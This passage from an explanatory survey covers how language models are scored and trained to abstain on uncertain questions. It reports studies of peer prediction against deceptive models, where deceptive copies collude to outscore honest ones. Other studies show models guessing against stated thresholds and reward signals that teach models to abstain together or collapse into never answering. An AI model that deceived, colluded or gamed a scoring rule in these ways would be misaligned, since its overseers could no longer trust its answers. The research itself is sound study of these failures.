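Part of the correlation exists because better models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on MMLU, which doesn't test forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The check on conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with them, but it was one of the best of ten checks tested on a small number of related models. On the news questions, the check on negations correlated with Brier scores in the wrong direction.

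A consistent forecaster can also be badly wrong. One that gives an event a 90% chance and its negation 10% is as consistent as one that gives them 10% and 90%, but if the event happens, the first gets a Brier score of 0.01 on it and the second gets 0.81. A forecaster who says 50% to everything passes the checks on negations and paraphrases. It fails the check on conditional probabilities, because if A has a 50% chance, and B has a 50% chance given A, the chance of both is 25%. It could pass that check too by treating every event as an independent coin toss and calculating joint probabilities correctly. A forecaster that may abstain can avoid any conflict by leaving one of the related questions blank, and it gets a perfect consistency record if it answers nothing.

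Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by adjusting them to better satisfy a particular consistency check. The adjusted forecasts became more consistent on that check, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Inconsistency is therefore a useful sign that something is wrong, but training a model to be consistent may not teach it anything else.

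### Peer prediction for language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026), Qiu, Carroll and Allen used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. They wanted a method that would work when the models being tested are too capable for any available judge to assess.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer provided the help scores

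ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If the expert's probability for the other answer rises from 5% to 20%, the score is ln 4 = 1.39. If it falls to 2%, the score is −0.92. Each participant's total covers all pairs of participants and all experts. The expert doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and consulted the answer keys only to check the results. In the training experiment, they first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct grades from a judge with 7 billion parameters worked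 less well.

They also prompted copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively. With an expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter model scored higher than the deceptive one on 80% of questions. Small experts often did better than large ones, and the method still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Judges that graded the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. The paper's explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so relies more on the answer it is shown, which increases the difference between helpful and misleading answers. Results varied widely between pairs of models, and in one pairing the honest copy scored higher on only 44% of questions.

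Spotting deception is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones. The next table shows how strongly an answer's score correlates with whether it was right, for judges and experts of different sizes.

| Parameters | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Direct grading | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

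Qiu and colleagues note that even good scores tend to correlate weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome. That may explain why the best figure is only 0.19, but not why the last two are negative. With the largest expert, wrong answers scored higher on average than right ones. When the researchers averaged the results by subject area, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.80 in mathematics, but −0.56 in general knowledge. This is discouraging for short factual questions, where people most want models to abstain when they don't know the answer.

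They recommend choosing an expert by testing several candidates on questions with known answers. That seems sensible given these results, but the method still needs an answer key for some questions, and the expert chosen this way must also be a good choice for questions without one.

In theory, if all the models share a prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them higher scores. A second theorem allows the priors to differ if the participants and experts are numerous and representative of the same population. Neither theorem rules out dishonest models working together. When two or three of four participants were deceptive, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceptive ones higher than the honest ones. A 360-million-parameter expert did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

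The experiments compare honest answers with deceptive ones, so they don't show how "I don't know" would score. A lone abstention should score about 0, because it barely changes the expert's prediction of another model's answer. If all the models abstain, their scores depend on how much seeing one abstention changes the expert's prediction of another. If the expert already predicted that every model would abstain, its prediction doesn't change and every model scores 0. If its probability of another abstention rises from 10% to 90%, each model scores ln 9, or about 2.2. Training on that score could teach models to abstain together, even on questions they could answer.

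### When models make the same mistakes

Most of the proofs assume that respondents' errors are independent given the truth. This assumption is doubtful for language models, which learn from much of the same text. If a popular website gives the wrong date for a battle, several models may repeat the error and seem to confirm one another.

Suppose ten models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and the correct answer is "yes" half the time. On 10% of the questions, a shared falsehood makes all ten wrong. On the rest, each model is right 8/9 of the time, independently of the others.

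| | Independent errors | Shared falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Two models agree | 68% | 82% |
| Two models are both wrong | 4% | 11% |
| All ten are wrong, when all ten agree | about 1 in a million | 27% |

A scorer who sees 82% agreement and assumes independent errors would conclude that each model is right 90% of the time. At a threshold of 0.85, she would want the models to answer every question, but at their actual accuracy of 80% they would do better overall to abstain. Under surrogate scores based on her estimate, a model that repeats a shared falsehood gets 1.125 points, while a model that gave the correct answer would lose 0.125.

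Subtracting chance agreement doesn't help when models share a falsehood, because they agree on that question and not on others. Adding more models from the same population doesn't help either. In a self-resolving market, later forecasters who repeat the falsehood would push the final forecast further from the truth. A model that abstained because it doubted the falsehood would score lower than the models that confidently repeated it, so training on these scores could make the problem worse.

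Qiu and colleagues' second theorem doesn't remove this problem. It concerns whether models report what they believe, and a large population of honest models can share a false belief. The models in their training experiment started as copies of one model, so they probably shared many errors. Another test mixed models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and weak experts could again detect deception. This result makes it less likely that the scores merely reward similar wording, but different companies may still train their models on the same falsehoods.

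A scorer can look for shared errors on questions with known answers. In the example, two models are both wrong on 11% of questions, nearly three times the 4% expected if their errors were independent. She can then give related models less weight or add respondents with other sources of information, such as people who have visited the archive. But the error rates may differ on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the ones she wants to score.

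If there is any chance of learning the truth, it is usually better to use it. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the scorer has only a small chance of checking a forecast. Suppose forecasters judge whether ten scientific studies would replicate, and the scorer can afford to repeat only one. If she picks the study at random after the forecasts are in and scores only the forecasts about it, each forecaster does best to be honest about all ten.

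## Do language models abstain when the stated score says they should?

Trivia questions are the easiest case for the scorer because she has an answer key. Before asking anything, she can tell a model how many points it will get for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. A model that maximised its expected score would then answer whenever its probability of being correct, p, was above the threshold t. The models researchers have tested often don't follow this rule, even when the instructions give the threshold as a percentage.

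### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) blame much of the problem on tests that count only right answers. On such a test, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a guess can't do worse than an abstention and sometimes does better. If a model has a 1% chance of answering each of a thousand questions correctly, guessing on all of them earns 10 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the ones that guess.

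Asking a model not to guess doesn't reliably stop it. In the 2025 preprint of the argument, OpenAI describes asking an open-source model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, with instructions to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Greater accuracy won't eliminate made-up answers, because some questions are unanswerable. But OpenAI argues that made-up answers aren't inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

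The proposed remedy is the open rubric, which puts the scoring rule in the question. The preprint's version states both a threshold and a penalty, but Moon points out that the penalty it prints for a 75% threshold is 2 points when it should be 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even point is 67%, so a model that was 70% sure would get a better expected score by answering, even though the stated threshold requires it to abstain. The simpler *Nature* version instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and states that an abstention counts as 75% correct.

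A stated rule could reduce guessing by changing how existing models reply, or by giving developers a reason to train future models differently. Most experiments so far test existing models. Even if those models ignore the rule, developers may respond to tests that use it.

### Four leading models

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four of the leading models of late 2025, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. They also tested a way to reduce errors by checking whether a model's answers were consistent. The next table shows the average scores per question that Moon quotes for the two highest penalties, without that check. A model that always abstained would score 0.

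| Model | Score at L = 3 (t = 0.75) | Score at L = 9 (t = 0.9) | Highest possible accuracy of its answers at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 | 75% |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 | 80% |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 | 77% |

All four models would have scored higher by leaving every question blank. The last column is calculated from the scores. At L = 9, the average score is coverage × (10 × accuracy − 9), where accuracy is the share of answered questions that the model got right. Coverage can't exceed 1, so a score of −1.01 means that at most 80% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were right, although it was instructed to answer only if it was at least 90% sure.

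The models' ranking also changes between L = 3 and L = 9. Gemini 3 Pro falls from first to last, and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from third to first.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the instructions had some effect. They may still have answered too often because they overestimated p or didn't compare it properly with the threshold. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right. Better calibration would help with overestimates, but it wouldn't fix a model that ignores the threshold.

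Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose won't usually add that the answer should be 99% certain. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would need to work out a sensible one from the question when none is given.

### One added line and three thresholds

Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate the possible causes. To follow a stated threshold and benefit from it, a model must treat abstention as an available reply, estimate its probability of being correct reasonably well, and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested these requirements on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Each had three saved versions from successive stages of training, for a total of 12.

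The models answered trivia questions under the *Nature* wording, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In half the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The next table shows how often the models abstained on 500 of the questions. It also includes Phi-4, a larger model that Moon tested separately.

| Model and instructions | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
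|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12, without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12, with the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Tulu 3 (released version), without the line | 2% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Tulu 3 (released version), with the line | 23% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Phi-4, without the line | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4, with the line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At t = 0.75, the added line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and 5.5 without it, although a model should abstain more when it needs to be surer.

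With the line, the average abstention rate was already 93% at t = 0.5, so it could not rise much. Phi-4's rate could have risen much more, but it rose by only about 3 points. Three other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of the questions, showed similarly small increases.

Other changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, stating the rule as points and penalties produced 24% abstention, and two paraphrases produced 35% and 10%. Telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55%. A scorer who used only one of these wordings could conclude that the models were reckless or cautious, depending on the wording.

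A model can abstain at the same rate at every threshold and still be following the rule. With the added line, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at t = 0.5. If its confidence in each of those 483 answers was below 50%, abstaining on them followed the rule at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. When Moon forbade abstention, the model got 32% of those questions right. So it had been withholding about 155 right answers, though it may not have been able to tell which ones they were.

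Without the line, models sometimes made pairs of decisions that no single value of p can justify. For example, a model might decline a question when it needs to be 50% sure but answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds and found them on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. Changing the threshold might have changed the model's estimate of p, and some of the reversals could be noise. Either way, the instructions would still not be a dependable way to control the model.

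At t = 0.75, all 12 versions scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The released OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of 1,000 questions and scored −0.23 per question, which means about 55% of its answers were right. The released Tulu 3 abstained on only 5% and scored −0.48, with about 62% of its answers right. Tulu 3 scored worse despite its higher accuracy because it gave more than three times as many answers.

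A larger model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33 at the same threshold, t = 0.75. It abstained on 36% of the questions, and about 88% of its answers were right. But it abstained at similar rates at other thresholds, 40% at t = 0.5 and 37% at t = 0.9, so its good score doesn't show that it followed the threshold. Its usual abstention rate happened to suit t = 0.75. At t = 0.9, answers with 88% accuracy would score below always abstaining.

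### Giving the model the probability

Perhaps the models lacked an accurate estimate of p, the probability that their answer was correct. To test this, Moon showed the 12 versions their own answers to 50 questions, stated a p for each answer, ranging from 20% to 95%, and asked whether they would give the answer or abstain.

The model then only has to compare its stated probability with the threshold t. If the stated probability is 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. If it is 95%, the model should answer at both thresholds, and if it is 20%, it should abstain at both. Moon's measure compares how much the model's choices change between thresholds when they should with how much they change when they shouldn't. A model that follows the rule exactly gets 1, and one that ignores the threshold gets 0.

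The average was 0.037, which alone doesn't show that the models misplaced the threshold. A model that becomes only gradually more willing to answer as the stated probability rises can get 0.05 even if its even point, where it is equally likely to answer or abstain, is exactly at the threshold. The 12 versions did respond gradually, but many of their even points were also in the wrong place. The released OLMo 3 had its even point at a stated probability of 55% when t was 0.5, which is close to correct, but at only 68% when t was 0.9. Tulu 3's even points were below the lowest stated probability and fell as the threshold rose.

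Two of the four models, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, may not have treated the stated probability as accurate. Their choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on that probability. Someone who is sure that the capital of Australia is Canberra might also ignore a note that gives the answer a 40% chance of being correct. OLMo 3's choices depended mostly on the stated probability, so this explanation fits its results poorly.

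The models did better when Moon replaced the actual question with a description of an unnamed quiz question and a candidate answer. The average rose from 0.037 to 0.182, and the three versions of Tulu 3 reached between 0.30 and 0.51. Some of these models can therefore make the comparison to some extent, but they do it much less when given a real question and their own answer.

Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31 with real questions, although Moon tested them on only 20 such questions. But when these models had to judge their own answers using the prompt with the added line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased abstention by only about 3 points. Applying a threshold to a number in the prompt is evidently easier than applying it to one's own uncertainty.

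### Applying the threshold outside the model

A scorer or developer can also let an ordinary program compare p with t. Moon first forbade abstention and collected each model's answers. In a fresh conversation, he asked the model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". These probabilities were often badly calibrated, so he used answers already known to be right or wrong to convert them into better estimates of p. The program then gave the answer only if the estimate was above t.

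This method, by design, can't answer more questions as the threshold rises. The table compares it with the added "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 versions. The gain is how far a score exceeds that of always abstaining, when a right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns t. Perfect selection would give every right answer and withhold every wrong one.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
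| Questions answered, added line | 7% | 9% | 8% |
| Questions answered, program | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| Accuracy of answers, added line | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy of answers, program | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Gain, added line | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Gain, program | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Gain, perfect selection | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

At t = 0.5, the program's answers were less accurate than the models' answers with the added line, but the program answered more than six times as many questions and scored clearly better. At 0.75 the difference in score was too small to be conclusive, and at 0.9 neither method gained much. When Moon made the program answer as many questions as the models had answered with the line, he found no clear difference in accuracy. Most of the program's advantage at 0.5 therefore seems to come from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better.

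Even the program gets only about a tenth of the possible gain at t = 0.75. It always applies the threshold correctly, so the rest of the loss comes from poor estimates of which answers are right.

The estimates also depend on where the known answers come from. The results in the table use questions from the same two collections for both calibration and testing. When Moon calibrated the program on TriviaQA and tested it on PopQA, the program answered 29% of the questions at t = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Only about 52% of those answers were right, although the program had estimated more than a 75% chance for each. When the collections were swapped, the program was too cautious but still beat the added line at t = 0.5.

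A developer who uses this method therefore needs known answers to questions like the ones users will ask. In a separate test at a penalty of 3, the released OLMo 3 averaged −0.89 per question without calibration, −0.04 when calibrated on 100 known answers, 0.02 with 200, and 0.04 with the full 2,540.

### Abstentions that don't say "I don't know"

These results also depend on what counts as an abstention. Without the added line, 12.7% of replies to the 75% rule both began by declining to answer and were judged abstentions by the main grader. In another 7.7%, the grader found no answer even though the first sentence contained no phrase such as "I don't know". Nearly all abstentions by Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 were of this second kind.

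A simple program that looked for such phrases in the first sentence missed them. It counted the released Tulu 3 as abstaining on 0.2% of questions, while the grader counted 5%. Moon checked 60 replies on which the two disagreed. The human-checked labels matched the grader on 87% and the program on 10%.

The difference can change a score considerably. At t = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 scored −0.23 per question under the main grader and −0.54 under the measure that Moon used for declared abstentions. Most of the gap comes from 143 of the 1,000 replies, which the grader counted as abstentions and the phrase rule counted as answers. About a quarter of those 143 had reached the length limit. When the model had to answer those 143 questions, it got only 18% right, so counting the replies as answers lowered its score.

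Each score has some justification. A user who asks for a poet's date of birth and gets three paragraphs about the poet's life without it hasn't received a false date. But they haven't received a clear "I don't know" either, and may not notice that the model failed to answer.

Moon's comparison of the models' decisions with their stated confidence also depended on the grader. Under the main grader, models were about 6 percentage points more likely to answer when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Under the phrase rule, they were about 3 points less likely. Moon treats these comparisons as evidence that the measurements are fragile, not as an explanation of how the models decide.

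### Training a model on two thresholds, then four

Moon also trained the released OLMo 3 to follow the rule. For each of about 2,300 trivia questions, he estimated the model's chance of being right. He then trained it to answer when this estimate was above the stated threshold and to say "I don't know" otherwise, using only thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. He also trained it to give its usual answer when the question came with no rule or with an instruction never to abstain.

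The trained model answered 31% of test questions at t = 0.5. It answered only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and almost none at 0.9. One likely reason is that answering was the right choice for only about 3% of the training questions at 0.9, so the model may have learned to treat the wording used there as an instruction to abstain.

The same training with thresholds of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 worked better. The model now answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it had not seen in training. For example, it answered 54% of questions at t = 0.4 and 19% at 0.6. At 0.75 it still did no better than always abstaining. It also failed a test, fixed in advance by Moon, that compared its decisions at each new threshold with the external program's. This was a single training run with both more examples and more thresholds,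 so we can't tell which helped.

A short added instruction made both models answer most questions instead of abstaining. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question at t = 0.75, the first model went from answering 1% of questions to about 93%, and the second model also answered 93%. They had apparently learned to abstain in response to a particular form of prompt, so a user who asked for a short answer would have got a guess.

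Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence went worse. In two of the three training runs, the resulting model's stated confidence was 29% for nearly every answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, both kinds of training gave positive scores at t = 0.75, though each was tried in only one run, on 500 questions. The failures on OLMo 3 therefore show that this recipe didn't work on that model, but they don't show that models can't learn to follow thresholds.

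Moon's models are small, and the questions are all short and factual. He fixed the main hypotheses before grading any replies, but the only evidence of this is his own record and one external timestamp. The frontier models in the *Nature* paper responded more to the threshold than Moon's did. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the same test, none of his four released models abstained detectably more at t = 0.9 than at 0.75. In three of the model families he tested, the larger model also responded more when he supplied the probability. Size may therefore explain part of the difference.

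### Does confidence drive abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, and first asked them without allowing the models to abstain. They measured each model's confidence in this round as the probability it gave to its chosen option, adjusted with a separate set of questions to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions with "5" as an option to abstain. The main analysis covered GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

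A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. The effect was about ten times larger than that of the other factors considered, such as the question's wording, its topic, and how easy it was to find relevant information. The models are therefore unlikely to have abstained only because certain kinds of question looked difficult.

The models also rated their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they helped predict abstention even after controlling for the probabilities. A model may therefore abstain partly because of something like doubt that has little to do with whether its answer is right.

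To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it was answering. They took 25 questions on which the model was confident and 25 on which it was less confident, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. Adding this difference made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

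The researchers found activity that influences abstention, but it is less clear whether that activity represents confidence in the answer. They chose the two groups by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the option to abstain, "5". The average probability of abstaining was 12% in the confident group and 27% in the other. The difference between the groups could therefore include a tendency to choose "5", and adding or removing that tendency would change the abstention rate regardless of the model's confidence in its answer.

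In the last part of the study, the models were instructed to choose an answer, rate their confidence in it, and abstain if the rating was below a stated threshold. They abstained more often as the threshold rose, but Moon notes that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. If one of four options is right, the most likely one has at least a 25% chance of being right. A model that rated its confidence accordingly and followed the rule would never have abstained at 10%. GPT-4o may have allowed for questions with no right option. The instructions in an earlier part of the study included a warning that there might be such questions, although every question did have a right option.

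Kumaran and colleagues' results are largely compatible with Moon's. Low confidence can cause a model to abstain even if its confidence cut-off barely changes with the stated threshold.

The instructions also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told the model to choose an answer, rate it and compare the rating with the threshold. Moon's main prompt did not spell out these steps, and his models were smaller. Earlier work that Moon cites supports the difference in instructions as an explanation. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found that leading models made better choices when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

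Two other studies from 2026 give mixed support to the idea that models respond to incentives. On RiskEval, a test by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, abstention barely changed as the stated penalty rose, according to Moon's summary. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. Moon's external program gave similar results, at least when it had suitable questions for calibration. The improvement also suggests that the models' stated confidence contained useful information about their accuracy that didn't affect whether they answered.

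In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. A reward of 0.5 with no penalty sets the same threshold for answering as a penalty of 1 with no reward, so a model that responds to one and not the other isn't maximising its expected score.

Moon's results at first seem to contradict *I-CALM*, because the threshold in the *Nature* wording is also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Mentioning a 50% threshold raised average abstention from 4% to 24%, but increasing the threshold to 90% brought no further rise. Moon suggests that models respond more to the existence of a reward than to its size. If so, the part of the instructions that models use least is the exact number, which carries all the information about how bad an error is.

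### What tests charge for an error

Some tests now penalize errors without relying on the model to follow a threshold. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and gives 0 for an abstention. Its penalty is therefore 1, which removes the automatic advantage of guessing. But an answer with a 50% chance of being right still scores as well on average as an abstention, which is too lenient for a question about a drug dose.

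Ravikumar proposes reporting scores at a range of penalties, which would let readers choose the penalty that suits their purpose. The scorer can ask each question once and calculate the score at every penalty from the same replies, which shows how well the model's usual caution suits different users. To find out whether the model adjusts when told how much an error matters, she has to ask again with a new threshold each time.

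If a model ignores the stated threshold, asking again at each threshold adds little except noise. If it does adjust, rescoring replies collected at one threshold underestimates how well it would do for a user who states another. For example, a model that answers everything at t = 0.5 and only its surest questions at t = 0.9 should get credit for both, but rescoring one set of replies at the other threshold would penalize it for answering too much or too little.

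Moon recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, how the questions it answers compare with those chosen by another method that answers the same number, and how abstentions were identified. His results on SimpleQA Verified show that a high abstention rate can be misleading. At t = 0.75, the released OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of the 200 questions and answered the other 24 incorrectly.

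## Can training on later grades teach a model when to abstain?

Stating the scoring rule in a prompt does not change the model itself. Developers can also train the model on the scores with reinforcement learning, which shifts it toward replies that earn higher rewards.

### From a grade to a training signal

For each training question, the model writes several replies, often eight. A grader marks each one as right, wrong or an abstention, and the scoring rule turns the mark into a reward. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

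Here are two groups of eight replies at L = 1.

| Group | Average reward | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 4 wrong, 2 abstentions | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 4 right, 2 wrong, 2 abstentions | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

The first group makes the model more likely to abstain on that question, and the second makes it less likely to. An abstention scores above the average whenever the share of the group's answers that are right is below t. The model doesn't have to estimate p during training, because its success rate over several attempts takes the place of p. It gets only one attempt at a new question, so it needs some way to recognise when it would probably be wrong.

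Rewarding only right answers can't teach a model when to abstain. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a group of responses containing one abstention and one wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither beats the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the abstention earns 0 instead, it has the higher advantage. When they trained a model with a reward that scored abstentions and wrong answers equally, it soon stopped abstaining almost entirely.

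### Never abstaining and always abstaining

Training can only strengthen replies that the model already produces occasionally. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of them even when the prompt allowed it. At that rate, a group of eight replies to the same question would include an abstention for about one question in 400. After training, the model never abstained, and it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong.

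One remedy is to show the model examples of abstaining before reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues first trained it to imitate model answers, 30% of which they had replaced at random with "I don't know", and then applied reinforcement learning. The model now abstained on 39% of the problems, but only 57% of the answers it gave were right. A model that declined its hardest problems should have got more than 66% right, so the warm-up probably made it worse at mathematics. A warm-up that replaced only the model's wrong answers worked even worse, with 21% right and 34% wrong.

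The opposite failure appeared on multiple-choice medical questions. A right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention r, so the threshold for answering was (1 + r)/2. The last two columns each give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| r | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49, 51, 0 | 61, 39, 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46, 46, 7 | 60, 33, 7 |
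| 0 | 0.50 | 15, 6, 78 | 56, 27, 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0, 0, 100 | 48, 10, 41 |

With four options, even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so never abstaining makes sense in the first row. In the last row, Granite stopped answering, although it must have been able to answer some questions correctly. Before training, it had been right on 47% of the questions, well below the threshold of 65%. Qwen had been right on 67.5% and kept answering. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but Granite's fall from 47 right answers to none is too large to be noise.

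Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this collapse can happen. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a third of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest. At t = 0.75 it should answer the easy third. But its overall accuracy is only 43%, so most groups push it towards abstaining. If its decisions depend partly on a general readiness to answer, it will also answer fewer of the easy questions. Once it hardly ever answers, nearly every group consists of eight abstentions with a reward of 0, and such groups don't push it back towards answering.

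The penalty that developers often add for drifting away from the original model may not prevent this. Che and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version of the decision, the penalty's effect on training weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement. The proofs don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters for answering and abstaining. But in the researchers' live tests, after only ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

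### A three-way reward

Wei and colleagues avoided collapse with the simplest rule, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with and without documents from a search. The table shows Llama's results with documents, with scores per hundred questions. The scores at L = 3 apply that penalty to the published percentages.

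| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 | −81.7 |
| Abstentions earn −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 | −58.2 |
| Abstentions earn 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| Abstentions earn 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Training with the three-way reward more than halved the model's errors and increased its right answers. Without documents, errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but right answers also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%.

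Wei and colleagues compared rewards for abstaining at a penalty of L = 1 and concluded that 0 is best, because 0.5 made the model abstain too much. But a reward of 0.5 sets a threshold of 0.75, which corresponds to L = 3, and at that penalty the model trained with 0.5 scores highest. Among these four models, each reward produced the best one for its own threshold.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, accept this and train a separate model for each penalty. According to Moon, these models beat an external threshold when the penalty was high. Mohamadi and colleagues also chain the models, so that when the most cautious one declines a question, it goes to a less cautious one. A user then learns something from which model answered, but the developer has to train and run several models.

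### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that states its confidence can serve users with different thresholds. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to give an answer and a confidence q. The reward is y − (y − q)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, and the first keeps the model from gaining by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The model always answers, and a user or program can hide the answer if q is too low.

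They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They compared the result with ordinary training on correctness and with a second model trained only to judge the first one's answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
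|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness reward and a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The confidence reward nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would have no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.235. The trained model's score of 0.21 is only slightly better. Most of the gain therefore comes from reducing overconfidence, and less of it from telling good answers from bad ones, which abstaining depends on.

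On mathematics problems, the separate judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the judge gave the right one higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 67% for the model trained with the confidence reward. A short warm-up on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty raised the model's figure to 78% too.

Che and colleagues recommend the same kind of reward to address collapse. A model that must always state a confidence can't abstain, so the training signal never disappears. In their experiments, coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved.

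### Training the model or filtering its answers

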